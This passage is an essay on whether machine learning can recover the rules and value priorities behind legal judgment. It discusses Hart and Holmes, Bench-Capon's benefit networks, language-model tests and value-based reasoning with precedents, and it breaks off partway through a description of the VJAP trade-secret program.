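# Can the values behind legal judgment be learned from data?

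## The question, the terms and the contents of legal data

Legal judgment means deciding what the law requires in a particular dispute. Judges and lawyers rely on written law, but also on priorities among values and on professional norms that they have only partly written down. Machine learning fits a computer model to examples so that the model can give answers about new ones. Researchers have tried to apply it to legal judgment for half a century. Pauline McBride notes in *The impact of data-driven legal technologies* that Mackaay and Robillard used machine learning to predict judgments as early as 1974.

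Other researchers wrote the law into computers by hand. *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP* (T.Y.S.S., Ashley and colleagues, 2024) describes a 1986 program that represented British immigration law as logical rules. Programs of this kind can show the steps from the facts to the conclusion, but experts have to build them rule by rule. Learning from data could spare them that labour, because courts have already produced the examples. But it is unclear whether a model trained on those examples learns the law, including the values that guide judges in applying it, or only learns to predict who wins.

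### A dispute in a park

Suppose a city bans vehicles from its park. A man hires out battery-powered toy cars there, and a child driving one knocks over a pedestrian, who breaks a wrist. The city wants to fine the man, the pedestrian wants compensation from him, and the child's mother refuses to pay the hire fee. The ban and the toy car come from the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* in *The Concept of Law* (1961) by the British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. The accident and the unpaid fee are added here.

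The fine depends on a rule, a legal norm that fixes the result once stated facts are present. If a vehicle is in the park, its owner pays. This rule is easy to apply to a bus but not to a toy car, because English speakers have no firm convention on whether a toy car is a vehicle. Hart called this feature of general words open texture, and he gave two reasons why better drafting cannot remove it. Lawmakers do not know every combination of facts that will arise, and they have not decided what they want in situations they never imagined. For example, the city council chose quiet over buses, but it never decided whether quiet matters more than children's fun.

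The walker's claim depends on "reasonable care", which is a standard, meaning a legal norm that leaves evaluation to whoever applies it. On Hart's account, a court applying this standard wants precautions that avert substantial harm without sacrificing too much of other respectable interests. The man may not learn whether he should have fenced off a track or limited the cars to walking pace until a court rules against him.

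One principle that bears on the quarrel over the fee is that no one should profit from their own wrong. A principle is a general reason that has weight but doesn't automatically decide a case. If the toy cars were illegal, this principle counts against letting the man collect. But the mother promised to pay and her child had the ride, which counts in his favor. A principle that is outweighed in one case can still have force in the next, and the philosopher Ronald Dworkin treated such principles as part of the law itself.

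All three claims rest on values, which are the goods that a legal decision protects or promotes. Here they are quiet, safety, play, the freedom to trade, and certainty in advance about what the ban covers. A judge who fined the man only because the car has wheels and a motor would be practising formalism, which means deciding by the stated law alone, without regard to sympathy, fairness or consequences. Her decision would provide some certainty but might sacrifice the other values.

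In the same example, a court last year fined a woman for riding a motor scooter through the park. That decision is a precedent, which later courts must follow or at least take into account. Its outcome is the fine, and its rationale is the rule or reasons that justify the fine. Several rationales fit this outcome. Scooters may be banned because they have motors, or because they are noisy. A toy car has a motor but makes almost no noise, so only the first rationale covers it. A thousand more fines for noisy scooters would not show which rationale is right. Only a decision about a quiet motor vehicle, or a noisy one without a motor, could do that. This problem, in which several different rules fit the same data equally well, is called underdetermination.

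Judges usually write down their reasons, which limits how their decisions can be interpreted. But later courts can "distinguish" a precedent by finding a legally relevant difference, or widen it by dropping a restriction. Hart held that no formulation of a rule drawn from cases is uniquely correct, but that in the vast majority of decided cases there is very little doubt about the rule. T.Y.S.S. and colleagues explain that lawyers in common-law countries such as England compare the facts of cases closely, while continental lawyers mostly work from codes and from commentaries that condense important decisions into general interpretive rules.

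### What a legal dataset holds

A legal dataset for machine learning may include statutes, judgments, and labels that people have attached to either. Statutes are the most orderly part, though they contain many vague words like "reasonable". A judgment normally has a statement of facts, reasons and an outcome, and each loses some information when it is converted into data.

Picking out the facts that matter is a large part of legal skill. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), Oliver Wendell Holmes gives the example of a client who wore a white hat when he signed a contract. His lawyer will leave out the hat because no court would decide differently on account of it. In a published judgment, somebody has already selected the facts, and did so while explaining a decision. T.Y.S.S. and colleagues warn that the fact sections of judgments are often highly selective summaries that fit the result. A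 model that reads them gets help that no lawyer has before trial, which makes it harder to measure how well the model predicts. Irrelevant details also remain after the selection. If one office's cases mostly fail and its clerks favour a certain phrase, the phrase becomes a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label but has no legal bearing on the result.

The reasons are the richest material, but they too have gaps. Holmes wrote that a judgment about the relative worth of competing grounds, "often an inarticulate and unconscious judgment", lies behind the logical form of a legal decision. He gave the example of an employer who honestly passes on false and damaging information about a servant. The law protects the employer because people have thought the free flow of information more important than protecting the servant. A later court can apply this rule without mentioning the ranking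 of values that produced it. Practitioners also follow and enforce tacit norms that they have not fully written down.

Outcomes lose the most detail when cases are turned into data. Researchers often record only whether a party won, based on the majority opinion, which leaves out dissents. A defendant who wins because the plaintiff lacked evidence gets the same label as one who wins on the law, although the first result may not help a defendant in a similar case decided on its merits. Legal experts who add labels by hand do not always agree with each other.

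Some disputes never enter the dataset because the parties settle or the court doesn't publish its decision, and a supreme court sees mainly the cases that somebody thought worth appealing. This distortion is called a selection effect. Changes in the law create another problem, which T.Y.S.S. and colleagues consider largely unaddressed. When a court changes the law, the data initially contain many examples of the old rule and hardly any of the new one.

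### Two forms of training

In the older form of training, each example pairs a description of a case, *x*, with a label, *y*, such as "violation" or "eligible". The model contains adjustable numbers, its parameters θ, and uses them to turn *x* into a probability for each possible label. A standard measure of its error on one example is

−log *p*θ(*y* | *x*),

the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label on file. With natural logarithms the error is about 0.1 if that probability was 90 per cent and about 2.3 if it was 10 per cent. The training program adjusts the parameters to lower the total error, many times over, and researchers then score the model on cases they held back. When the label is a court's decision, this is outcome prediction. The formula contains no term for reasons. One model that relies on motors and another that relies on noise will get the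 same score on a file of noisy scooters.

A language model starts from the same arithmetic, but the label is the next word (or piece of a word) in a long text. If the text is a judgment, the model is trained to predict the court's stated reasons as well as the result. Developers usually add a second stage, in which people or other models compare or grade the language model's answers, and further training makes it more likely to produce the kinds of answers that do well. In one common version, a separate model learns to give each answer a score *r*, so that the probability of a rater preferring answer *a* to answer *b* is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))).

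This second stage matters for any claim about legal values because the raters need not be judges, and they may reward an answer for sounding kind or cautious. If a finished model puts fairness ahead of certainty, that preference could have come from courts, novels and newspapers, or the raters. Label-fitting also involves human choices. Vanderstichele (2019), in *The Normative Value of Legal Analytics*, argues that a model's purpose and design can implicitly introduce norms through its engineers' decisions.

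Hart's simplest illustration of learning from example fits both forms. A father takes off his hat on entering a church and tells his son that this is the right way to behave. The boy has to work out whether he must also use his left hand or put the hat under the seat. He gets it right because he already knows what sort of thing adults care about. A small model that learns only from labelled cases has no such background. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about what people care about. That is the main reason to expect more of it, and also a reason to check whether its answers come from the legal materials at all.

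### Prediction and obligation

Holmes came close to equating the law with perfect prediction of court decisions. He asked his audience to look at the law as a "bad man" does, someone indifferent to ethics who wants to keep his money and stay out of jail. This man cares only about what the courts are likely to do, and Holmes defined the law as "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". He saw a duty to keep a contract as a prediction that you must pay damages if you break it. He even thought that lawyers could reconstruct the body of the law from one generation's reports if all the earlier ones had burned. This optimism about legal data is in tension with his remark about unconscious value judgments, because lawyers could rebuild the pattern of decisions from the reports without recovering what moved the judges.

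Hart answered him in *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, another chapter of the same book. He imagined an observer who watches a traffic signal and notes that when it turns red, the cars will probably stop. The observer treats the light as a sign that cars will stop, as clouds are a sign of rain, while the drivers treat it as a reason to stop and to criticise anyone who does not. Hart called the drivers' position the internal point of view. He also objected, more simply, that a man who has bribed the police and the court still has an obligation to do military service, even if he runs no risk of punishment for dodging it. Saying this would be a contradiction if having an obligation meant being likely to suffer for disobeying.

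The prediction theory is weakest when applied to judges. An adviser can forecast what a court will do, but a judge who asks what the law requires uses the rule as a standard for getting the ruling right, not as a way to forecast it. Hart still accepted that prediction has a role. When the wording of a rule doesn't settle a case, a guarded forecast is often the best a lawyer can offer. In other cases, forecasts succeed because judges follow rules, much as one can predict that chess players will move the bishop diagonally.

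On Shapiro's reading in *What Is the Internal Point of View?* (2006), a person who takes the internal point of view towards a rule is committed to conforming to it, criticising those who break it, treating such criticism as legitimate and expressing it in words like "ought". This commitment does not require moral approval, so a judge can take the internal point of view even if she applies the law only to collect her salary.

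The disagreement bears on machine learning because of what philosophers call the is-ought gap. If records show that courts fined the owners of toy cars in nine cases out of ten, it does not follow that the nine decisions were right or that the tenth was wrong. Getting from "courts do fine" to "courts ought to fine" requires a further premise that contains an "ought". Law supplies one through the doctrine of precedent, which requires courts to follow certain earlier decisions. This makes the gap narrower in law than in, say, the study of eating habits. But the doctrine is itself a norm, and it allows courts to distinguish or overrule earlier decisions. Past decisions also include mistakes. Hart compared a supreme court to the official scorer in a game, whose rulings are final but can still be wrong under the scoring rule. A model that learns only from past decisions will learn their mistakes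 too.

Language models make this harder to judge because judgments often use the word "ought" and the models can reproduce it. According to Shapiro, "You ought to take off your hat in church" normally expresses acceptance of a rule, while "Episcopalians accept a rule requiring men to take off their hats" only reports that others accept it. When a model writes that the owner ought to pay, the sentence has the first form but may only be a prediction of what a judge would write.

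McBride argues that models produce text from statistical patterns, and that neither a correct answer nor a step-by-step explanation is evidence of legal reasoning. She contrasts this with the legal scholar Eugene Volokh's view that models should be judged by their outputs, provided that these include persuasive explanatory opinions and not just results. McBride was writing about the systems of 2023, but her warning against inferring reasoning from outputs does not depend on those systems' weaknesses. Her stronger claim, that the process has nothing to do with legal reasoning, goes further than her argument supports, because a description of how a model was trained does not settle what the trained model computes. People often apply rules by intuition too. Hart argues that the setting distinguishes a chess player's move from that of a baby who happens to push the piece to the right square,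 since the player can justify the move by the rule and will criticise moves that break it. Judges can fake such justification by inventing reasons afterwards, and Hart admitted that tests for this pretence are fallible, though not hopelessly so. A model's stated reasons need the same kind of testing, by seeing what happens to its answers when the facts change or when someone challenges them.

### Four tests

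Claims that a model has "learned the law" can mean four different things, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Predicting outcomes. The model names the winner in cases it has not seen, more often than a crude guess such as always backing the side that usually wins. Success would prove that the input contains signals of the result. It would not prove that those signals have any legal relevance.

2. Recovering the rule. Researchers build cases to isolate the rule, for example two park cases that differ only in whether the vehicle has a motor. The answer should change with the facts that matter under the rule and stay put when only the hat changes colour. Success would prove that the model's answers follow the rule over the range tested. It would not prove that the model can tell when the rule deserves an exception, or that the rule is a good one.

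3. Weighing values in new conflicts as competent judges do. The conflict has to be absent from the training data, and where good judges divide, the comparison has to be with their spread of answers. Success would prove that the model's priorities match those of the judges. It would not prove that the judges are right, or that the priorities came from legal sources.

4. Justifying or revising the rule. The model gives reasons that lawyers can check against the sources and that really govern its answers, and it can show why an accepted rule or precedent is mistaken. Success would prove that the model can do more than repeat the record of what courts have done. It would not prove that the model accepts the law as binding, and it would not give the output legal force: Vanderstichele concludes that what an algorithm derives from case law is not itself law.

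## Neural networks and a welfare benefit whose rule is known

It is hard to tell whether a model has recovered the rule behind real judgments, because lawyers may not agree on what the rule is. Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, avoided this problem by inventing a rule. He wrote a program that generated cases from it, trained small neural networks on them, and compared what the networks had learned with the rule. A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units, and training adjusts the strength of the links between them. Critics objected that a network gives answers without explaining them, which matters more in law than in speech recognition.

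### Six conditions and 64 facts

The invented benefit pays pensioners' expenses for visiting a husband or wife in hospital. An applicant qualifies only if all six of these conditions hold:

1. The applicant has reached pensionable age, which is 60 for a woman and 65 for a man.
2. The applicant paid contributions in at least four of the last five years.
3. The applicant is the patient's husband or wife.
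4. The applicant is not absent from the United Kingdom.
5. The applicant has no more than £3,000 in capital.
6. The hospital is within 50 miles if the patient is staying there, or beyond 50 miles if the patient attends as an out-patient.

The distance condition is odd social policy, but it makes the effect of one fact depend on another, as often happens in law. None of the conditions is vague, so the benefit depends on a rule rather than a standard. Bench-Capon also ran versions with blurred boundaries and got broadly the same results.

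Twelve facts determine whether someone qualifies: age, sex, the five contribution years, marriage, absence, capital, distance and type of patient. The program added 52 irrelevant facts to each case as a test of whether they would mislead the networks. Of the 2,400 training cases, 1,200 were applicants who qualified and 1,200 were refusals, 200 for each condition. The program made each refused applicant fail the chosen condition and filled in the remaining facts at random, so most also failed other conditions. Steging, Renooij and Verheij later repeated the experiment and reported an average of 4.1 failed conditions per refusal in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (2021).

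### What the accuracy score concealed

On 2,000 new cases, the network with one hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output) classified 99.25 per cent correctly. Networks with two and three hidden layers scored 98.90 and 98.75 per cent. Bench-Capon then tested them on applicants who met every condition except possibly the one on age, and varied the age from 0 to 100. The networks with one and two hidden layers classified these applicants as eligible at almost any age, including early childhood. In the network with three hidden layers, the least accurate, age and sex had some effect, but the age thresholds were far too low and were 15 years apart for men and women instead of five. Distance did not affect any network's output.

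One example shows how a network can do so well while leaving out two conditions. A man of 40 visits his wife, an in-patient 20 miles away. He lives in Britain, has paid all five years' contributions and has £1,000 in the bank. The rule refuses him on age alone. A model that checks everything except age and distance finds no failed condition and wrongly classifies him as eligible. If he had paid only two years' contributions and had £7,000, the same model would refuse him, and the score would count this as correct although his age played no part. Most of the refusals in the training data are like this second case.

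Bench-Capon worked out how rarely the shortcut fails. He assumed that a condition has an even chance of failing when the program has not deliberately made it fail. A model that checks four conditions catches all 800 refusals aimed at those four. Of the 400 aimed at age or distance, each of the four checks catches half of those that are left, so the number that slip through is

400 × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 25.

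He calculates that 25 mistakes in 2,400 cases is an accuracy of 98.95 per cent, very close to what the networks achieved. Checking one condition would catch 700 of the 1,200 refusals, and checking three would catch 1,125.

This also explains why training did not close the gap. Once a network applies four conditions, it makes very few errors from which it could learn the other two. The distance condition is especially hard to learn because its two facts are informative only in combination. In-patients qualify about as often as out-patients, and people who live near the hospital qualify about as often as people who live far away.

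### Tests that isolate one condition

The replication used modern software and repeated every run 50 times. Steging and colleagues also built test sets in which every applicant meets five conditions and the remaining one decides the result. A network can do well on such a set only if it has learned that condition. They compared this to programmers testing one component of a program at a time. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, for the network with one hidden layer.

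| Training cases | Ordinary test cases | Refusals fail one condition only | Only age and sex decide | Only distance and patient type decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary | 98.97 | 72.39 | 52.14 | 50.05 |
| 50,000 ordinary | 99.80 | 80.98 | 60.22 | 64.44 |
| 50,000 with single-failure refusals | 99.64 | 98.53 | 98.51 | 97.17 |

Half of the applicants in the distance test are eligible, so a program that classified everybody as eligible would score 50 per cent. The network trained on 2,400 ordinary cases hardly did better. In the age test, 57.5 per cent of applicants are ineligible, so a program that classified everybody as ineligible would have scored higher than the network's 52 per cent.

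With a score of 72 per cent, the network seems to have learned even less than Bench-Capon's explanation implies. A model that applied four conditions perfectly and left out two would get all the eligible applicants and two thirds of the single-failure refusals right, for a score of 83 per cent. The network must therefore have applied at least one of the other four conditions loosely too. Bench-Capon's own networks scored between 72 and 77 per cent on similar cases, so they must have done the same.

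Training on twenty times as much ordinary data helped only a little. In the replication, random applicants failed the contributions and capital conditions more than half the time, which made the shortcut even less likely to cause errors. With the ranges that Steging and colleagues used, a model that ignored age and distance would score about 99.8 per cent on ordinary cases, the same as the network scored after training on 50,000 of them.

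Changing the kind of training case made far more difference. When each refused applicant in the training data failed exactly one condition, ignoring any condition led to errors, and the network's scores on the age and distance tests rose above 97 per cent. With only 2,400 training cases, the change still raised these scores by roughly 30 percentage points. Steging and colleagues also tried a benefit with only the age and distance conditions and no irrelevant facts. Networks learned both conditions almost perfectly, even from ordinary cases. They could therefore represent the two conditions, and had missed them earlier because ignoring them caused few errors on the original training data.

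### Two rules that fit the same cases

Underdetermination is a more stubborn problem, because even a perfect score on the training data doesn't show which rule is correct. Možina, Žabkar and colleagues (2006), in *Argument Based Machine Learning Applied to Law*, found an example in the benefit data. The true age condition is 60 for women and 65 for men. A simpler condition, 60 for everybody, differs only for men aged 60 to 64. Every man of that age in the training data also failed some other condition, so the data could not distinguish the two age conditions.

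Both versions of the rule refuse a man of 62 with £5,000 in capital. If he had £1,000 and met the other conditions, the true rule would still refuse him, but the simpler one would pay him. The data contained no such man, so both versions gave the right answer in every case, and no learning method could have used those cases to tell them apart. Learning programs tend to select the simpler of two rules that fit equally well, so here they would tend to select the wrong one.

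Možina and colleagues used CN2, a program that produces readable if-then rules, rather than a neural network. From the benefit data it produced six rules, which were 99 per cent accurate on both old and new cases. Five were right or very nearly right. The sixth excluded everyone over 89, although the benefit has no such age limit, and no rule covered the benefit's distance condition. An official reading the rules would probably question the age limit, but she would have no reason to notice that the distance condition was missing unless she already knew about it.

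The researchers then added reasons to the data. The program picked out the case it most often got wrong, and an expert explained that decision, for instance by pointing out that the hospital was too far away for an in-patient. After seven such explanations, accuracy reached 99.8 per cent. The program had dropped its false rule about people over 89 and now had two distance rules whose threshold was within about 2 per cent of the true one. This is encouraging for law, where decisions often come with reasons. However, the program still lacked the different pension age for men, because the expert explained only cases it misclassified and no case in the data exposed this gap.

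Real decisions would be harder to learn from because many are wrong. Možina and colleagues cite a 2004 British parliamentary report that found a 50 per cent error rate for one disability benefit. When they replaced the outcomes of a fifth of their training cases with random ones, accuracy fell to 89 per cent without the expert's reasons and 92 per cent with them.

### A test with Dutch tort law

Steging and colleagues repeated the exercise with a real rule, the duty to repair damage under the Dutch Civil Code. A person has this duty only if they committed an unlawful act that caused damage and the act is imputable to them. *Arguments, rules and cases in law* (Steging, Renooij and colleagues, 2023) quotes the statute, under which an act is imputable if it results from the person's fault or from a cause for which they are answerable "according to law or common opinion". The researchers reduced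 the rule to ten yes-or-no facts. The cases were still artificial, and somebody had already decided what counted as fault or common opinion.

Ten such facts can combine in 1,024 ways, of which 112 create a duty to repair. Networks trained on 5,000 cases, enough to cover nearly all the combinations, were almost perfect, though a lookup table would have done as well. Networks trained on 500 cases scored 98 to 99 per cent on ordinary test cases, but 91 to 94 per cent on 128 cases in which only imputability decided the result.

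But finding a duty every time would score 87.5 per cent, because 112 of the 128 acts were imputable. The 2021 paper states that the network with three hidden layers got 87.5 per cent of the cases without imputability wrong, and concludes that the networks "largely ignored the concept of imputability". Its own accuracy table doesn't support that figure. That error rate would mean 14 mistakes in the 16 cases without imputability, and at most 89 per cent accuracy overall. The table gives this network 91.45 per cent, or about 11 mistakes. Even if all 11 were among those 16 cases, the error rate on them would be 68 per cent. By the same calculation, it is at most 70 per cent for the network with one hidden layer and 45 per cent for the network with two.

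The 87.5 per cent seems to come from the network's average output of 0.875 on those cases, which is not an error rate. The conclusion still holds in a weaker form, because a network that misses imputability in half or two thirds of the cases that depend on it has not learned the condition. The formulas in both papers swap the names of unlawfulness and imputability, but the number of cases in the test set fits the statutory meaning of imputability.

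The cause is probably the same as with the benefit. Of the 912 combinations that create no duty, only 16 fail on imputability alone. A training set of 500 cases, half of them without a duty, would contain about four such cases.

### Whether better data solves the problem

A defender of machine learning can reply that the training data were at fault, not the networks. The results with single-failure refusals support this. Bench-Capon also gave a reason to expect real data to be better than his. People seldom apply for a benefit when they fail every condition, so refused claimants would tend to fail only one or two conditions, and by small margins. But he warned against relying on this, because it assumes that claimants understand the conditions.

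His main answer was that nobody could have prepared the better training set without knowing the conditions. The usual score would not have shown that it was needed either. His network with one hidden layer scored 99.25 per cent on ordinary cases whether it was trained on ordinary data or on single-failure refusals. Yet the retrained network came much closer to the rule. It had the correct five-year gap between men and women, although it placed the thresholds at 50 and 45 instead of 65 and 60. Inspecting the network's weights did not help either, because sex did not stand out from some of the irrelevant facts. The test method that Steging and colleagues propose also requires an expert who knows which conditions to isolate.

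The requirement is a little weaker than it sounds, because someone who cannot state a rule may still be able to apply it. A researcher could take an eligible applicant, change one fact at a time and ask an experienced official to decide each version. This would quickly uncover the distance condition, but it would uncover the different pension ages only if the researcher happened to start with a woman between 60 and 64. Courts don't decide invented cases on request, so a researcher who works from published judgments usually has to use the cases that exist. The shortcut a model learns from such judgments may also be a spurious cue, whereas Bench-Capon's networks at least relied on genuine conditions.

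### Later tests with language models

The 1993 networks are now of historical interest, because a language model can read a benefit's conditions in plain English and nobody needs to infer them from 2,400 decisions. The difference between giving the right answer and applying the right rule still matters, whether a model learns from examples or receives the rule in words.

Some language models are good at learning from examples. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025), models had to work out a logical rule from labelled objects and apply it to new ones, and some were about as accurate as people. According to the paper, this accuracy doesn't establish that they had found the same rules as people, or any logical rule. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) tested models in text games with hidden rules and asked them to state the rules. Models that stated the rules better tended to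 play more efficiently, but the correlation was weaker than for people (0.54 against 0.85). The models' ability varied a good deal between tasks, and they may sometimes have succeeded by retrieving examples they had already seen.

Having the rule in words doesn't remove the difficulty. *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025) turned logical structures into puzzles about conflicting witnesses, and leading models of the time often failed even simple ones. In *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave a model a rule and a case, and asked whether changing one piece of evidence could change the decision. If a benefit requires both residence and employment, a mistake about residence affects the decision for an applicant who has a job but not for one who doesn't. A model can decide both cases correctly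 without detecting this difference. After training designed for this task, their model answered 68.28 per cent of such questions correctly, more than any of the six methods they compared it with.

The closest modern counterpart to the single-failure data comes from Chinese criminal law. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *PROSE*, built 11,478 pairs of cases covering 261 charges. Each pair has one version whose facts establish the charge and another in which a single decisive condition has been changed so that they no longer do. They used a language model to help write the altered versions, and criminal law specialists inspected a sample. After training on about 9,200 of the pairs, two open language models, with eight and nine billion parameters, each classified about 99 per cent of new cases from such pairs correctly.

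The researchers also tested the models on 270 cases from other collections, each in four versions: one with the full facts, one with a shorter but still sufficient account, one without the decisive support, and one with only the accusation. Accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, the score a program would get by finding every charge established. The trained models did almost exactly that, accepting 94 to 97 per cent of the unsupported charges. Before this training, the eight-billion-parameter model had accepted 85 per cent of them in one collection and 63 per cent in the other, so training on the carefully matched pairs had made it worse at rejecting them.

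This weakens the case for better data, because a model trained on data that isolate single conditions can learn how the researchers built their examples. Jeong and Lee (2026) had warned in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* that training on synthetic innocent defendants lets models rely on "artificial cues of innocence". The comparison is a little harsh, though, because the training pairs changed a fact while the later test removed evidence, which added a kind of doubt the pairs had not covered.

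Wang and colleagues got better results by editing a small part of each model while limiting the loss of correct guilty verdicts. The edited models scored 87 to 91 per cent on the pairs and 67 to 72 per cent on the other collections, where they still accepted nearly half of the unsupported charges. Both models are small by the standards of 2026, and larger ones may do better. Tests of larger models would also need to include changes that should make no difference. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) combines altered facts that should lead to a different statute with planted instructions, such as a fabricated authority or a demand for a particular verdict, that should not change the answer.

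## Deriving the weight of values from wild-animal and trade-secret precedents

The hospital-visit benefit had six conditions but no competing values. When values compete, the outcome of a case is some evidence of which value the court put first. Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to infer these priorities from outcomes, and several have started with three old cases about wild animals that nobody owned yet.

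### A fox, some ducks and a shoal of fish

Bench-Capon (2001), in *Truth and Consequence*, retells the three cases. In Pierson v Post, a man was hunting a fox with horse and hounds when another man killed it and carried it off. The hunter sued and lost because he had never had possession of the fox. In Keeble v Hickeringill, the plaintiff lured wild ducks to his own pond and shot them for a local poulterer. The defendant maliciously fired guns to scare the ducks away, and the plaintiff won. In Young v Hitchens, one commercial fisherman was closing his net when another sped into the gap, spread his own net and took the fish. The first fisherman sued and lost. Pierson is a New York case and the other two are English, but researchers treat them as one line of precedent.

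Programs that reason with cases often describe each case by its factors, which are recurring types of fact that favour one side in a particular kind of dispute. Bench-Capon uses five factors here.

| Case | Favours the plaintiff | Favours the defendant | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pierson | nothing | not caught, open land | defendant |
| Keeble | livelihood, own land | not caught | plaintiff |
| Young | livelihood | not caught, rival livelihood, open land | defendant |

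HYPO, a program by Rissland and Ashley, generates the arguments that lawyers build from such lists. In Young, the defendant would cite Pierson, where the plaintiff had not caught the animal either. The plaintiff would reply that he, unlike the fox hunter, was earning a living, and would cite Keeble to show that a plaintiff can win without a capture. The defendant would then point out that Keeble owned his pond, and that both parties in Young were earning a living. These arguments are all sensible, but HYPO does not determine which side has the better argument.

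Berman and Hafner argued in 1993 that the missing element was the purpose behind each decision. On Bench-Capon's account of their argument, the court in Pierson wanted certainty and public order, because a right to sue over any animal one had chased would cause endless quarrels. The court in Keeble wanted to encourage a trade that supplied the nation's markets. This reason does not apply in Young, since the fish reach the market whichever man nets them. The plaintiff was earning his living in both Keeble and Young, but this does not count when his rival is in the same trade, and without it Young looks like Pierson.

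Berman and Hafner found a plainer example in GREBE, a program for cases about injuries at work. In one precedent, someone injured while fetching iced water for workers at an oil-drilling site had won compensation. GREBE used this precedent to support a teacher who went to fetch sandwiches for her lunch, but it rated the argument weaker because the school was not especially hot. The heat had mattered in the precedent only because it explained why the drilling crew needed iced water.

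### From winning facts to winning values

Bench-Capon therefore links each factor to a purpose that the court promotes by deciding for the side the factor favours. He uses three purposes: encouraging economically valuable activity, keeping the law clear, and letting people enjoy their property. He links livelihood to economic activity and lack of capture to clarity. Open land is linked to property because everybody has an equal right to use common land. Ownership of the pond helps the plaintiff under property but the defendant under clarity, because owning a pond doesn't clearly make you the owner of ducks that land on it.

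Bench-Capon and Sartor turned this idea into a general method in 2003. Grabmair (2016), in *Modeling Purposive Legal Argumentation and Case Outcome Prediction Using Argument Schemes*, explains how it works. Each precedent yields two conflicting rules, one that joins all the plaintiff's factors into a reason for the plaintiff and one that does the same for the defendant. The outcome shows which rule has priority. Replacing the factors with the values they promote turns this priority into a preference between sets of values. Leaving aside the complication about the pond, Keeble becomes

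{economic activity, property} > {clarity}.

This preference can decide cases with different facts. Bench-Capon suggests that a medal for an activity would, like a livelihood, help show that the activity is valuable. An amateur with a medal for duck hunting and a pond of his own would therefore win under the Keeble preference, although the court in Keeble never considered medals. The method can decide cases that a comparison of facts cannot, but only by assuming that a medal promotes economic activity as much as a livelihood does. Young adds nothing new, because the defendant had all three values on his side and the plaintiff had only one of them.

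Bench-Capon and Sartor asked whether values can be ordered, and whether several minor values can together outweigh a major one. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Lomfeld (2020), in *Encoding Legal Balancing*, quote these questions and attach conditions to each preference between values. In their example, health security outweighs freedom of movement if there is a pandemic and voluntary measures have failed. Stating the conditions prevents a court's choice in an emergency from becoming a general ranking. But the outcome of a precedent alone doesn't determine which of its circumstances count as conditions, so someone has to decide.

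Bench-Capon admits that a ranking of purposes does not explain why one purpose should come first. He answers that judges are supposed to take the ranking from society and change it as society changes. In a series of domestic violence cases, for example, courts at first gave priority to property rights in the marital home, and later to a home free of violence for a woman and her children. He thinks people dislike the idea of a computer judge because reflecting a community's values "requires that the life of the community be lived". In his example, though, the change showed in the courts' decisions, so a program might learn it from them, but only after judges had made it.

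### The reason model

The philosopher John Horty's reason model works with factors instead of values, so it can claim less from each case. It describes a precedent by the factors present, a rule and an outcome. The rule has the form *U* → *s*, where *s* is the winning side and *U*, the court's reason, contains one or more of the factors that favour that side. If *L* is the set of all factors that favoured the loser, the decision creates the priority

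*U* > *L*.

Adding factors to a reason never weakens it, and removing factors from the opposing reason never strengthens it. So the precedent also establishes that *V* > *W* whenever reason *V* includes every factor in *U* and reason *W* contains only factors in *L*.

Precedents are consistent if they never rank *V* above *W* and also *W* above *V*. In a new case, the court may decide for a side if it can give a reason that keeps the precedents consistent. The precedents bind the court if only one side can win under this rule. If either side can win, the case is open, and the decision will add a new priority.

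Suppose the three courts had given tidy reasons, which created these priorities:

- Pierson: {not caught} > { }
- Keeble: {livelihood, own land} > {not caught}
- Young: {not caught, rival livelihood} > {livelihood}

In an invented fourth case, a commercial fisherman is closing his net in open water when a neighbour, who does not fish but has a grudge, drives the fish away with a motorboat. The fisherman's livelihood counts in his favour, but he has not yet caught the fish and is in open water, and both facts favour the neighbour.

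A decision for the fisherman needs the priority {livelihood} > {not caught, open land}. Young doesn't rule this out, because the reason for that decision included a rival livelihood and the neighbour has none. A decision for the neighbour could rest on {not caught} > {livelihood}, which is consistent with Keeble because the plaintiff in Keeble also owned the land. Pierson doesn't help because the fox hunter had no factor on his side, so the precedents leave the case open. Values don't settle it either, since economic activity outweighed clarity in Keeble only when property was on the same side.

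If the court in Young had given the lack of capture as its whole reason, the priority would be {not caught} > {livelihood}, and the fisherman would have to lose. The facts and outcome of Young are the same in both versions, so a program that learns only from facts and outcomes cannot determine whether the fourth case is open. An earlier model by Prakken and Sartor, which Bench-Capon describes, avoids this difficulty by always taking all the winner's factors as the reason, but precedents then bind less often. If two professionals chased the same bird over a third person's land, the first version of Young would decide the case for the defendant under Horty's model. Under Prakken and Sartor's model, the case would remain open, because Young also involved open water.

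The list of factors matters just as much. Bench-Capon's five do not include malice, though the man who scared Keeble's ducks acted from malice, as does the neighbour with the motorboat. If malice were a sixth factor, the court could rule for the fisherman even under the broad version of Young, because that decision did not rank lack of capture above livelihood and malice together. Bench-Capon notes that the result in Pierson depends partly on the choice of factors.

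### Learning weights from 121 trade-secret cases

A priority records which reason won but not by how much. Grabmair's program VJAP (Value Judgment-based Argumentative Prediction) uses numbers instead. It deals with American trade-secret law, in which a company sues a competitor for misusing its product information. The plaintiff must show that the information was valuable, that it took care to keep it secret, and that the defendant used it after a breach of confidence or other improper conduct.

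Legal experts had marked the cases with 26 factors for earlier programs. Grabmair chose four values: the plaintiff's property, the plaintiff's confidentiality, fair competition, and the public's freedom to use public information. He also decided which factors affect which values and how, for instance by protecting an interest or waiving it.

One example is *Dynamics Research Corp. v. Analytic Sciences Corp.*, a 1980 Massachusetts case. The plaintiff was the only maker of its product, took security measures and had a nondisclosure agreement with the defendant. But the agreement did not specify which information was confidential, and the plaintiff had disclosed its information in a public forum. VJAP handles a case like this in five steps.

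1. It looks up how the facts affect the values. The security measures and the agreement each protect property and confidentiality. The public disclosure waives both interests and strengthens the public's claim to use the information.
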